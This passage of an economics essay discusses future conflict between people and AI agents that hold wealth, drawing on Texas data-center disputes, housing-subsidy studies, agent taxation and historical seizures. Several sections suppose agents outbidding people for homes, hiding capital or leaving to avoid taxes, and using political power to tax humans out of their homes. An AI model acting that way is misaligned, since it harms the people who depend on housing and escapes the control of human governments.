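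Each household therefore has a reason to save more than the others. With λ at 1, the one-year interest rate starts at about 10 or 16 percent, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival households believe. Without the competition for AI labor, it would be about 3 percent. Long-term rates rise too. Under one of the forecasts, the 30-year rate is 12.2 percent instead of 7.2 percent, so the monthly payment on a $300,000 mortgage would be about $3,140 instead of $2,040.

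The households in Maresca's model all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so they finish equal. As in a prisoner's dilemma, they all give up consumption and none gains an advantage. The model shows how households could race to save if they expect a division by wealth, but it does not show how their wealth would become unequal. It also assumes a fixed total amount of AI labor, which makes the competition fiercer than it would be if people could build more chips. Households save around 80 percent of output at first, which Maresca calls extreme. He also thinks most real households do not share the beliefs he gives them. A family with no savings could not join the race even if it did share them.

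### Data centers, homes and household power

The nearest observable case is the competition between data centers and households for land and electricity. It is a dispute among humans, in which companies want to build, some landowners want to sell or lease to them, and neighbors worry about their water and electricity bills.

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a pause on connecting new data centers to the state's main power grid until regulators had audited the projects. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). That is more than five times the state's record demand of 91 gigawatts, set on July 22 (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026). Abbott said he wanted to keep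 energy affordable, protect the grid and preserve water.

Companies will build far less than the full 474 gigawatts. The head of the state's utility commission said in June that much of this demand would never arrive (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). But even a tenth of it would add about 47 gigawatts, roughly half of the July record.

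The audit at least made companies more forthcoming. Only 28 of 377 data center firms had answered an earlier survey about their water and power use, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power*. Once a grid connection depended on answering, 93 percent of 465 projects replied, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story reprinted by La Nación.

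In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, but the state's environmental agency resumed reviewing them in mid-November, before the grid operator had published its findings. By then Abbott had lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws. The first permit after the pause appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Local activists say it and other projects nearby will use up water and raise energy bills. Korinek cited technology companies' spending on server farms as a sign that machines were absorbing a growing share of resources. The Darden School of Business, where he teaches, put that spending at $20 billion for all of 2018, less than this one project costs.

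Texas partly protects households from being outbid for electricity. A state law passed in 2025 requires large new users to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and to accept being cut off in an emergency. In a severe shortage, a household could therefore keep its heating even if a data center would pay more for the electricity. But wealthy developers can avoid some of these limits. Projects that generate all their own power may be exempt from the state's pause on connecting data centers to the grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). These projects don't compete with households for grid electricity, but they still need land, and often gas and water.

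There is much less evidence about housing. Kern reports that rents are up nearly 50 percent in Abilene, a Texas city where Oracle has taken delivery of six of the eight buildings on a huge AI campus. He does not say over what period or why. Demand from construction workers may have raised rents more than the loss of land that could have held homes. The city's sales tax revenue through May was also up 34 percent from the previous year. Oracle's representatives promise 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. Landlords in Abilene have probably benefited from the boom, but tenants who don't work on the campus may be paying higher rent and getting little in return.

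## What support through housing and subsidies would cost and provoke

If data centers push up rents in a town like Abilene, the government could send tenants money, pay part of their rent, build homes, or stop data centers from buying land there. Any of these could keep the man who lost his bookkeeping job housed. But agents and owners would lose something different under each, and some would protect him longer than others.

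Housing support looks affordable today partly because most people don't receive it. *The Incidence of Housing Allowances* (Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Finland spent 0.66 percent of its GDP in 2020 on its general housing allowance, which went to about 15 percent of households. Paying every household the same average amount would have cost about 4.4 percent of GDP. Even that would not have covered people's rent, since the allowance paid only a little more than half the rent in the small private apartments the paper studied.

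### Six forms of support

| Form | Who pays | What the person can rely on | What an agent or its owner could object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Taxpayers, every year | A sum of money, which buys less housing as rents rise | The recipient does nothing in return |
| Housing voucher | Taxpayers, every year | Part of the rent, if a landlord accepts the voucher | Landlords may keep much of the money |
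| Public housing | Taxpayers, who also give up other uses of the land | A home at a set rent, while the government maintains it | The site would earn more as a server hall |
| Subsidized energy and food | Taxpayers, or other customers through higher prices | A quantity of power or food | Agents need the same power, and people may waste what is cheap |
| Land reserved for humans | Agents that cannot bid, and landowners who cannot sell to them | A place where agents cannot outbid him | The law excludes agents even when they would pay more |
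| Shares in capital | Whoever buys or gives up the shares | Dividends that rise and fall with profits | Existing owners may lose part of their companies |

These forms of support correspond roughly to two of Korinek's three remedies, guaranteed incomes and property reserved for humans. His third was to steer technology. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) doubt that governments could keep steering technology toward helping workers once labor had lost most of its value. But they think inventions that made human necessities cheaper would remain useful at any stage.

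Cash lets the man decide what he needs. However, the September 2026 survey *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* points out that an equal payment to everyone leaves the differences between incomes unchanged. The payment's effect on inequality therefore depends on whose taxes fund it. A fixed sum would also soon become trivial in a fast-growing economy. The government could tie the payment to total output or to the capital stock, but owners of capital would then have a reason to lobby for a measure that grew more slowly.

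Support in kind protects better against rising prices than cash does. Suppose the man is entitled to 900 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, and agents bid the price up from 10 cents to 50 cents per kilowatt-hour. He still gets all 900, whereas the $90 that used to buy them would now buy only 180. But he would be using electricity that an agent would pay $450 for. If the law let him sell what he did not need, he could turn down the heating and keep the money, and less power would be wasted.

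Governments already protect households from some of this competition. According to *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, data centers in Virginia raised the price of reserving power capacity by 833 percent. Regulators created a separate rate class to shield households, but the average monthly bill still rose by $11.

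Universal basic capital would give everyone a right to a share of the income from capital, and these shares would grow automatically with the economy. *Redistributive Policies* favors this approach, along with basic incomes that are funded by capital taxes and rise with capital income. It warns that people must not be able to sell or accumulate their shares, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. It also discusses a proposal under which large firms would transfer part of their stock to a public fund. Each firm's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so that it could not avoid the transfer by moving its headquarters abroad.

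The survey's model leaves out land and energy, however, so although its ranking shows which policies would reduce income inequality, it can't be used to determine which would let the man afford a home in a town full of server halls.

CSIS proposes an "AI Homestead," named after the Homestead Act, which transferred 270 million acres of American public land to private owners, to the detriment of native peoples. Instead of land, the proposal would, among other things, offer vouchers for AI training, give people economic rights in their data and require worker ownership in some federally supported ventures. In return for major federal permits and support, the largest cloud companies would have to contribute computing capacity to local pools, which schools and entrepreneurs could use at below-market rates.

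CSIS says that the computing requirement is not a tax on success, but the requirement would cost companies money much as a tax would, and it would take the resource that agents need most. Training and cheap computing mainly help people who can still sell what they make with them. If agents did everything better, a person would do best to rent their computing time to an agent, assuming the rules allowed it. The pool would then be useful to them as a form of capital.

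### Why housing is the hard case

Agents cannot make more land in the center of a town, so a promise to house people there could become more expensive to keep even as a promise to feed them became cheaper, as in the example of the 100 plots.

A government budget can leave out much of this cost. Suppose a public apartment costs $1,000 a month to maintain, and its share of the land would otherwise rent for $500. If agents later offer $5,000 a month for the same land, the full monthly cost, including the forgone rent, rises from $1,500 to $6,000, even though the tenant's life has not changed. The budget still shows only the $1,000 for maintenance.

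An agent that wanted the site might point out that the government could lease it out, house the tenant elsewhere for $1,500 and have $3,500 left over. This would be a reasonable offer if the tenant received part of the gain and did not mind moving. But he may depend on his neighbors, and agents may want his next home too.

Housing is also easier to see than most other support. A small tax on every company's capital has no obvious location, whereas an agent that cannot expand can identify the apartment building in its way. People react similarly to data centers. CSIS reports that $98 billion of data center projects were blocked or delayed in one quarter of 2025. It is conjecture that agents would care about what is visible, as voters do.

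The conflict would remain if the government gave people cash, because they would use some of it to bid for homes. Agents would then face the same demand for land at auctions rather than in planning decisions.

Reserving land for humans would stop agents from bidding on it. Korinek calls such property a "human reservation" and describes the property rights as restricted. If the restriction meant that people could not sell to agents, a plot that an agent would buy for $1 million might sell for $200,000 among humans, which the man might be able to afford. But a person who already owned the plot would lose $800,000 and might resent the rule as much as any agent. Some owners would probably try to evade the rule by holding land on behalf of agents.

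A looser rule would let people lease reserved land to agents and keep the rent. Less land would then be put to low-value uses, but a person in debt might lease out his only home. The law could prevent this by allowing leases only on land beyond what people needed for housing. Agents could still object that the rule excluded them for being AI systems. As Assadi warns, such rules give agents a common cause, though they would have less to gain by acting on it if the reserve were modest.

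### Who gains from a rent subsidy

Landlords may receive much of the money a government spends to help tenants. Suppose every tenant in a town gets $400 a month toward rent. They can pay more, so they look for larger or better homes, and rents rise until supply matches demand.

The size of the increase depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which landlords increase the housing they offer when rents rise by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which tenants increase the housing they want when their own cost falls by 1 percent. If *s* is the subsidy and *r* is the increase in rent, the tenant's cost falls by *s* − *r*. Supply and demand grow by the same amount when

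e_s × *r* = e_d × (*s* − *r*),

which gives

*r* = *s* × e_d / (e_s + e_d).

With a subsidy of $400, e_s = 0.2 and e_d = 0.6, rent rises by $300 and the tenant gains $100. Landlords get three-quarters of the money because they are slow to provide more housing. The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes and assumes that every tenant receives the subsidy. If only some do, rents rise less, but tenants without the subsidy also have to pay the increase.

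Agents could change this result if landlords could easily turn server halls into homes, because a small increase in rent would then bring many more homes onto the market. With e_s = 1.8, rent would rise by only $100 and the tenant would keep $300. But rents would start higher, because landlords would charge tenants at least what agents would pay for the same land. Each new home would also take space from an agent. Zoning that kept agents out of residential areas would lower the initial rent but let landlords capture more of any subsidy.

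Now suppose that a tax on agents' businesses pays for the original subsidy. The dispute depends on who receives the extra $300:

| Landlord | Where the $300 goes | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A person | To a human property owner | Agents' owners complain that they pay $400 to give the tenant $100 |
| A firm that also runs agents | Back to a business that pays the tax | Firms that own housing support the subsidy, and firms that own none oppose it |
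| An agent with property rights | To the agent's own savings | People object that money meant for them is making an agent richer |
| The government | To the public budget | Agents object that the government is holding valuable land |

The subsidy would cause the most trouble if the landlord were an agent. An agent that owned 100 apartments would receive an extra $360,000 a year from the subsidy, which it could spend on more land. The program would then help the agent outbid the people it was meant to protect. The government could recover some of the $300 by taxing land rents, but that tax wouldn't reach the part of the rent that pays for the building.

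### What happened when governments subsidized rent

The results of actual programs vary widely, partly because their rules differ. Americans with housing vouchers typically pay 30 percent of their income in rent, and the government pays the rest up to a ceiling. If the rent is below the ceiling, the landlord can raise it to the ceiling without costing the tenant anything.

*How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?* (Collinson and Ganong, 2018) examines a 2005 correction to the government's rent estimates, which sharply raised voucher rent ceilings in some places and lowered them in others. Each $1 increase in the ceiling raised voucher holders' rents by 46 cents over six years, while the measured quality of their homes and neighborhoods rose by only 5 cents. A second test used a detailed survey of housing conditions to account for repairs and better maintenance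 that the first measure may have missed. It found that rents rose by 47 cents, with no significant improvement in quality.

In 2015, Finland raised the housing allowance for small apartments by about €70 a month more than for mid-sized ones, with almost no effect on rents. Eerola and colleagues found that each extra euro raised rents by about 1 cent, with a standard error of 2.6 cents. They suggest that few tenants changed apartments because moving is costly and most people claim the allowance only briefly. The allowance's rent ceiling may also have mattered, because it limited 83 percent of payments in their data, so most recipients would have paid any rent increase themselves. But the study compared small apartments with larger ones, so it would have missed an increase that affected both equally.

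British studies also disagree. *The incidence of UK housing benefit* estimates that landlords bore 60 percent to two-thirds of the cuts made in 1996 and 1997. *The curious incidence of rent subsidies* (2019) estimates that tenants bore about 90 percent of the loss in the short run when a later reform cut support for about a million households. So a government that cut housing support to satisfy agents or their owners could not count on landlords to absorb the loss.

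Researchers found that middle-income tenants in New Zealand who received a housing supplement paid 7.3 percent more rent in 2023 than those who did not (RNZ, *The billions spent on NZ's accommodation supplement is failing to make rent*). Recipients may have had better homes, so this is weak evidence that landlords captured the money. The researchers also found that mortgage subsidies narrowed the gap between richer and poorer households more than rent subsidies did (University of Auckland, *Renters miss out on real relief from housing subsidy*, 2025).

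A subsidy also doesn't help someone whom landlords turn away. In an American experiment described in *Landlords and access to opportunity*, mentioning a voucher halved replies from landlords in neighborhoods with good prospects. Raising the voucher's payment limit by $450 a month did not change how most landlords screened tenants.

Better subsidy rules can help tenants without costing more. When Dallas replaced its single rent ceiling for vouchers with one for each ZIP code, voucher holders who signed new leases moved to noticeably better neighborhoods, as measured by crime, poverty, unemployment and school results. Collinson and Ganong estimate that the change had no net cost over the years they studied, because savings in cheap areas offset higher payments in expensive ones.

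All this evidence comes from housing markets where the tenants and most rival bidders were human. It is useful for designing a subsidy but cannot show how high rents would rise if AI agents competed for the same land.

### Taxing agents to support people

Taxes on wages could not pay for this support if people earned very little. Korinek and Lockwood derive a formula for the most that a tax on labor can raise as a share of output:

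(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of output and ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when they take home less per hour. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50 percent of output when capital earns a third, but less than 10 percent when capital earns nine-tenths.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to raise all its current tax revenue. But the tax would miss an agent that spent all its income on more servers, because most consumption taxes exempt business investment. If agents came to own most capital and reinvest most of their income, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital itself.

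They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because a high tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at about 4 percent. With different assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, and with capital growing by 20 percent a year before tax, the best tax rate is about 11 percent.

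Suppose agents start with 1,000 units of capital that grows to 1,200 in a year. A 4 percent tax on the total gives people 48 units and leaves the agents 1,152, while an 11 percent tax gives people 132 and leaves the agents 1,068. If capital keeps growing by 20 percent a year before tax, the lower tax brings in more every year from the fifteenth on.

The rates sound low because they apply to all the capital rather than to the year's gain. The 4 percent tax takes 24 percent of the gain, and the 11 percent tax takes 66 percent. Patel's agent tolerates a tax of up to 30 percent. If it counted the gain as its income, it would stay if taxed at 4 percent and leave if taxed at 11 percent.

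Korinek and Lockwood's model cannot capture this choice, because its AI system has no way to leave, hide its capital or fight. The government in the model also ignores the system's welfare when setting the rate. Their result therefore shows which tax would be best for people, assuming that agents comply.

Agents would find it harder to avoid taxes on land and electricity. Nobody can move land abroad, and meters already record how much power a server hall uses. A reader of the AI publication Transformer notes that companies already pay property tax on real estate and equipment, so this revenue would not disappear if people owned less. But *Redistributive Policies* cites an estimate by Trammell and Patel that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income. Even a tax that took all of that income would raise little unless the share grew.

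The survey is more pessimistic about taxes on tokens, which *Position* recommends. It expects AI software to become so plentiful that it earns a negligible share of income, while the scarce hardware earns nearly all of it. If so, token taxes might help for a while but could not fund permanent support.

Another proposal in the survey would cap the production of robots and computing hardware, sell permits to the highest bidders and give the revenue to citizens. Agents might object to the cap more than to the price. An agent can earn more to pay a tax, but under a cap, it can get more computing power only if another agent gets less.

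### When agents set the taxes

If agents gained political power, they could use the same taxes against people. Many economists like taxes on the unimproved value of land, which Henry George made famous in the nineteenth century, because they do not reduce the amount of land. But the tax depends on what the land would earn in its most valuable use, so occupants may owe more than they can afford.

The man's apartment might have room for several hundred server racks. If agents would pay $20,000 a month for the site and the tax took 80 percent of that, he would owe $16,000 a month. Agents with a majority of the votes could set a rate that forced out everyone without a large income, without seizing any homes. A more extreme government could tax people for the atoms in their bodies, on the grounds that agents could use the carbon more productively.

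Optimists reply that people could own index funds or other assets that gain value as the economy grows. This would work if the assets grew as fast as the tax. Suppose the tax takes half of the man's investment income at first, then grows by 10 percent a year while his income grows by 8 percent. After about 38 years, the tax would take all of that income. He would be safer if he owned valuable land elsewhere, since his rents might then rise with his tax.

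They also reply, much as Assadi does about robbery, that agents who taxed one unproductive group out of existence would have to worry about others doing the same to them. The Amish, for example, still have their farms, although other people could use the land. And even if agents as a group would profit from a ruinous tax, they might not agree on one.

The fear of being the next target seems less likely to deter agents from supporting taxes than from robbery. A land tax can apply to everyone under the same rule, so productive agents that can pay it may not feel threatened. Agents that expect to become obsolete would have more reason to oppose it. How many would oppose it depends on how cautious agents are and how much they rely on one another, and nobody knows either of these.

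How the government distributes the revenue could matter more than the tax rate. Suppose a tax takes the full rent of 1 unit from each of 100 plots, and people live on 40 of them. If the government divides the revenue only among people, they pay 40 units and receive 100. If it divides the revenue equally among 8 billion people and 8 trillion agents, people still pay 40 but receive only about 0.1 in total.

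### Rules that might reduce the dispute

No study has tested how AI agents with their own wealth would respond to taxes or housing programs, so what follows is conjecture based on economic models and human experience.

A predictable tax would probably cause less conflict than an occasional large one. An agent can plan around a known yearly rate, but if the government suddenly took 40 percent of its capital, it would have reason to hide the rest. Korinek and Lockwood make a similar point about human owners. A single unexpected tax on existing capital is efficient in theory, because the investment has already been made, but it looks like expropriation, and a government cannot easily convince people that it will not do it again. They note that an unexpected increase in a consumption tax also partly taxes existing wealth.

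Settling the rules early would help for a similar reason. Developers and investors would know what they would owe before deciding whether to build agents, and later agents would start out under an existing tax. But an early decision could lock in a bad rate, since a plausible change in assumptions raises Korinek and Lockwood's best rate from 4 to 11 percent. Legislators could instead set a formula that adjusts to growth, which would be harder to explain but should lead to fewer political fights.

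Giving people assets could also replace a yearly argument over grants with a single argument over ownership. Korinek and Lockwood regard public funds that own shares in AI companies as a kind of insurance. The shares would pay modest returns if AI progress stalled and probably much more if AI replaced most labor, which is when people would need the money. Owners would have little to complain about if the government bought the shares at the market price, but they might call it expropriation if they had to hand them over.

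A fund that held only shares in AI companies could still leave the man unable to pay his rent, because land prices might rise faster than profits. The fund could also buy land while it was relatively cheap. Then if agents bid up rents, tenants' income from the fund would rise too.

The government could guarantee the man a home of a certain size and quality in his town, but not on a particular plot. An agent that wanted his site could pay for an equally good home nearby and compensate him for the trouble of moving. If he had the right to refuse, the agent would have to offer enough to make the move worthwhile to him.

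## What happened to groups that depended on others' work

A right to refuse an agent's offer for one's home is useful only while somebody enforces it. People who live on others' work have always had this problem, and their history roughly tests the competing views. If Assadi is right, stronger groups should mostly have left such people alone, and those that robbed them should have regretted it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, such people should have lost their share once nobody needed them. No group in history could copy itself or do without food, so it is easier to show from these cases that an argument fails among humans than that it would work with agents.

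### Pensioners

Pensioners produce little for the workers who support them and could not overpower those workers, yet they have kept their incomes for generations. In 1960, about five American workers paid into Social Security, the federal pension program, for every person who drew from it. The ratio is now below three to one, and the program still pays full benefits.

Americans do not own their Social Security pensions. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, paid into the program for 19 years. The government deported him in 1956 because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension because he had been deported. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court allowed this and held that workers have no property right to future benefits. Congress could therefore cut everyone's pension next year, though the votes of pensioners and of workers who expect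 to retire make that unlikely.

Votes protect pensioners less well when the money comes from outside the electorate. Greece repeatedly cut pensions after 2010 because its foreign lenders demanded lower public spending. Greek pensioners could vote out their own government, but not the lenders. Humans would be in a similar position if they relied on AI agents that had no vote but could withhold their output.

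### How Irish landlords lost their land

Irish landlords owned land that others farmed, much as humans might own land while agents do the work. In 1870, about 3 percent of Irish farmers owned their farms, and the rest paid rent. By 1929, about 97 percent were owners. The landlords lost their land mostly through legal sales.

Tenants gained leverage when they began organizing rent strikes in 1879 and when many of them got the vote in 1884. The British government lent them money to buy their farms, but sales had nearly stopped by the start of the twentieth century because the landlords who wanted to sell had already done so (Cosgrove 2010). The Wyndham Act of 1903 offered better terms. Landlords received 20 to 24 times their net annual rent plus a 12 percent bonus (Irish Farmers Journal, *Where have all the landlords gone*). Tenants repaid the government over 68.5 years in installments lower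 than their old rents (*Land Purchase Acts of 1903 and 1909*).

Suppose a farm brought in £10 a year in rent and sold for 22 times that, or £220. With the bonus, the landlord received about £246, which would replace his rent if he invested it at about 4 percent. The tenant was better off if his yearly installment was less than the £10 rent, or about 4.5 percent of the price. Both could gain because the government paid the bonus and lent the tenant the price at low interest for two generations.

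By 1914, landlords had sold 9.2 million acres for just over £82 million, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *The Irish land question*. Estimates of how many farmers had become owners vary. Ask About Ireland's *The Great War and Irish Revolution* says about 80 percent of tenant farmers had bought their holdings by 1914, while Irish Farmers Journal's *Ireland's land questions* says 63 percent of occupiers were owners in 1916.

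The landlords' money often lasted less than a generation. Lord Clonbrock received £250,000 and invested it in shares around the world, according to Ask About Ireland's *Rise and Fall*. After the First World War, income tax and death duties rose sharply, and the crash of 1929 wiped out many landed families' investments. People who exchanged their land for shares in AI companies would run a similar risk, even if nobody took the shares from them.

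The sales did not bring peace either. During the War of Independence and the Civil War that followed, people set fire to about a fifth of Ireland's 1,500 "Big Houses," the landlords' mansions, according to The Irish Times. The Irish Republican Army burned the first houses to keep British forces from using them, and later burned others in retaliation for what those forces did. Buying out the landlords may have eased the dispute over rent, but it did not settle who would govern Ireland.

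The landlords also had few friends nearby. Most Protestant landlords hired Protestant servants from outside the neighborhood, so local people had little contact with the landlords except when the rent was due, according to The Irish Times' *Fall of the 'big house'*. Humans might become similarly isolated if their only contact with agents was collecting rent and taxes from them.

The landlords got such good terms partly because they sold while they still had power. Until 1911, the House of Lords, where many large landowners sat, could block any bill. This supports Laine's advice to secure a claim on output early. But a rich government also paid for the landlords' deal, and humans and agents would have no third party with money of its own.

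### Whether seizure hurt the seizers

Assadi's argument works only if people who rob the weak lose more than they gain. His main example is "War Communism," the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalized industry, took grain from peasants and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent, and the combined population of Moscow and what is now St. Petersburg by almost 60 percent.

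The collapse was real, but these figures overstate the effect of the policy because Russia was also going through a civil war and a foreign blockade just after losing a world war. They also combine the effects of two kinds of seizure. In late 1917, the Bolsheviks abolished the nobles' ownership of their estates without compensation, and peasants divided the land. The Bolsheviks then took the peasants' grain, and the peasants sowed less because they could not keep the surplus. In 1921, Lenin replaced the grain seizures with a tax. Farm output recovered to roughly its prewar level within about five years, although the nobles never got their land back.

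Taking grain from the people who grew it was a disaster, but taking land from nobles who lived on rent did not prevent a recovery. Humans who lived on the output of AI agents would be in the nobles' position. Assadi could reply that the seizures hurt the Bolsheviks in other ways. For example, they refused to repay the old government's debts, which made it hard for them to borrow abroad, but their party stayed in power for about 70 years.

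Assadi also says that Thomas Jefferson wanted the Cherokee to adopt modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could sell the rest, partly under coercion. He considers this plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. Andrew Jackson instead drove the Cherokee off their land. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans, because other Indian nations could no longer trust American offers and the wars that followed cost more.

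The contrast between the two presidents is too sharp. Jefferson's government promised Georgia in 1802 that it would end Cherokee title there once it could do so peaceably, and Jefferson himself suggested moving eastern Native nations across the Mississippi. After the removal, other Native nations kept negotiating with the United States and signed dozens more treaties, though often under duress.

Assadi is right that the policy was expensive. The war to remove the Seminole from Florida lasted seven years and killed about 1,500 American soldiers. But federal taxpayers and soldiers bore most of the burden, while Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery. An AI agent would have a similar incentive to take from people if it could keep what it took and leave others to deal with the consequences.

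The Cherokee case is also a problem for Assadi's argument because the Cherokee had already joined the legal system around them. They had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws did not apply on their land. But they had no vote in Georgia or in Congress, and Georgia did not comply with the ruling, nor did President Jackson enforce it.

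Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case of a total seizure that benefited the seizers. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and to the lack of any authority the British could negotiate with. The second point is doubtful, because in the early 1830s a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the surviving Tasmanians to stop fighting. They seem to have understood him to promise that they could return to their country, but the government sent them to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Assadi also understates how many of their descendants survive, since an Aboriginal community still lives in Tasmania.

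The British therefore had little to fear from breaking a deal with the Tasmanians. The colonists got the land for their sheep, and their own property remained secure. White Americans also kept investing after the removal of the Cherokee. In both cases, robbing outsiders did not make insiders fear that they would be next. If agents regarded humans as outsiders, the focal point that Assadi relies on might not protect humans either.

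Assadi gives better examples of conquerors showing restraint. Aztec royals became Spanish nobles after the conquest of Mexico, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. He also writes that the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their farms into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. But these conquerors needed local people to grow food or help them govern, and the adviser's argument would not work for people who produced nothing to tax.

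### When the productive group is the target

Sometimes a poorer majority controls the state while a minority does much of the business. This resembles a future in which AI agents earn most of the income but humans still have the votes and control the police.

In 1972, Idi Amin ordered most of Uganda's Asians, who owned much of its trade and industry, to leave within 90 days. His government gave many of their businesses to soldiers and supporters, who often could not run them, and the economy shrank. This fits Assadi's warning about seizure. But many of Amin's supporters got rich, and he stayed in power until Tanzanian troops overthrew him in 1979. The decline mainly hurt ordinary Ugandans. A later government invited the Asians back and returned much of their property.

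People who seized AI agents' servers could likewise lose the output they depended on. However, the Ugandan Asians took their skills with them, while a government that seized the servers might be able to keep the agents running. Seizing AI agents' property could therefore be more tempting, unless the agents could move abroad first or refuse to work.

Malaysia tried to redistribute wealth more gradually. After riots in 1969 that killed about 200 people, mostly ethnic Chinese, the government set out to raise the share of company stock owned by Malays and other indigenous groups to 30 percent by 1990. That share rose from about 2 percent to about 20 percent. The Chinese share also rose, because foreigners' share fell and the economy grew fast enough to create many new companies.

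Malaysia has had no riots on that scale since. This is encouraging for Korinek and Lockwood's idea of a public fund that buys shares, because the minority had less reason to resist when it was also getting richer. But the government also limited political debate, and fast growth might have calmed the country on its own. Malaysia also had foreign owners whose share could shrink, whereas in an economy owned only by humans and agents, one side's share could rise only if the other's fell.

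### Rich regions that pay for poor ones

People in rich regions often resent supporting poorer ones. "They believe that they are subsidizing poorer regions," the political scientist Donald Horowitz wrote. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) quotes him and cites Slovenia and Croatia, the richest republics of Yugoslavia, which broke away in 1991.

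Catalonia is a less clear case. Its residents pay more in taxes than they receive in public spending, by roughly 5 to 8 percent of the region's output depending on the estimate. Many supporters of independence cite this gap, but it had existed for decades before support for independence more than doubled between 2010 and 2013. By then Spain had entered a severe recession, and its Constitutional Court had struck down parts of Catalonia's new statute of self-government. The transfers may have helped turn these events into a movement for independence, but they cannot explain its timing.

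Italy's Northern League complained for years that Rome was wasting northerners' money, and in 1996 it called for the north's independence. It later demanded only more regional control over taxes, and by 2018 it was campaigning throughout Italy. Western Germany has sent large sums to the east since reunification, but no serious movement to secede has formed in the west. Most western Germans regarded easterners as part of the same nation, and both groups could argue about the cost in a shared parliament.

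Rich regions can threaten to leave, as Patel's agents could, but a region has to take its land and people along. An agent might need only a data center in another country, so it could leave over a smaller grievance. Most agents would also lack whatever made western Germans willing to pay, unless developers trained them to care about people.

### What the civil war data show

These cases could mislead because they are famous. Larger studies distinguish vertical inequality, among individuals, from horizontal inequality, between groups. Inequality between humans and agents would be horizontal.

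Cederman and colleagues laid maps of where ethnic groups live over estimates of local economic output. They compared each group's output per person, *g*, with the country's average, *G*, and measured the gap as

[ln(*g*/*G*)]².

This measure is zero for a group at the average, and it is the same for a group with half the average as for one with twice the average. The data covered about 450 groups a year from 1991 to 2005, or 6,438 group-years, and civil wars began in 52 of those group-years.

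In the study's main model, a group three times as rich as average, or a third as rich, had about eight times an average group's odds of entering a civil war. For a group twice or half as rich as average, the odds were about 2.3 times as high. Exclusion from national government roughly tripled the odds. The yearly risk averaged less than 1 percent, so even among very unequal groups, most stayed at peace in any given year.

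The size of the effect is uncertain. The main model excludes groups of fewer than 500,000 people, because the maps measure their wealth poorly, so it includes only 42 outbreaks of war. With the small groups included, a threefold gap multiplied the odds of war by about 2.2. The figure was similar when the researchers extended the data back to 1946.

Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann (2015), in *Triangulating horizontal inequality*, added household surveys and satellite images of lights at night. The result for poor groups remained. A group three times poorer than average had about 2.4 times the odds of a group just below the average, mostly if it was also excluded from power. The result for rich groups was much weaker and disappeared when they used only the surveys. Some of the groups that looked richest, such as the Ijaw in Nigeria, were poor people who lived near oil fields where burning gas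 lit up the night sky. They warn against generalizing from Slovenia and Croatia.

Halvard Buhaug, working with Cederman and Gleditsch, also found a higher risk of civil war in countries where one ethnic group is far poorer than average or large groups are excluded from power. A 2018 literature review by Hillesund, Bahgat and colleagues, *Horizontal inequality and armed conflict*, found solid support for the link among relatively deprived groups. But the Asia Foundation's *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2020) describes the link as certain only for civil war, and only for economic and political inequality between ethnic groups at the national level.

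Most disputes between humans and agents would probably be nonviolent and concern taxes, zoning and wages. The research is less helpful for these disputes, because Hillesund and Østby (2022) found robust evidence that group inequality increases violent mobilization but inconsistent evidence that it increases nonviolent conflict.

### Grievance or opportunity

The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler and the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin think grievance explains little about civil war. Every society has angry people, so these researchers look for what lets some of those people fight, such as a weak state or money for weapons. They found no link between civil war and inequality among individuals.

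Cederman and colleagues answer that civil wars are fights between groups, so a measure of inequality among individuals misses the cause. They find that unequal groups fight more often than others, which should not happen if grievances are as common and irrelevant as the skeptics claim. This is a good reply to the claim that inequality is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that resentment causes the fighting, because they measured wealth and political power rather than resentment. Some other researchers find that inequality within ethnic groups matters more than inequality between them. A group with both rich and poor members has money to pay for a war and people who will fight for wages.

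Conflict could also cause inequality. *The Conflict–Inequality Trap* (Nygård, Dahlum and colleagues, 2019) examined conflicts in 120 countries from 1989 to 2018. Wars that lasted more than five years and killed more than 1,000 people in battle were followed by substantially higher inequality between regions, often for many years. Smaller conflicts were not systematically followed by higher inequality.

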